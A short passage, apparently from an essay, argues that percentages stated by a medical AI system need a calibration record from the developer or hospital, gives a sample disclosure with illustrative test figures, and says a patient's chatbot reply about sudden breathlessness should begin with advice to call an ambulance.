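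If an answer includes a percentage, the reader needs to know how the system produced it and how often answers with similar percentages were right. The model can't supply that record from a single conversation, so the developer or hospital has to. An adequate note might read: "The model stated this confidence when asked. In our tests of this version on 400 emergency cases, answers with a stated confidence of 85% to 95% were right 84% of the time. For patients with sudden breathlessness, 41 of 47 such answers were right."

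Those figures are of little use to a patient at home. If the woman types her symptoms into a chatbot, the reply should start with advice to call an ambulance.
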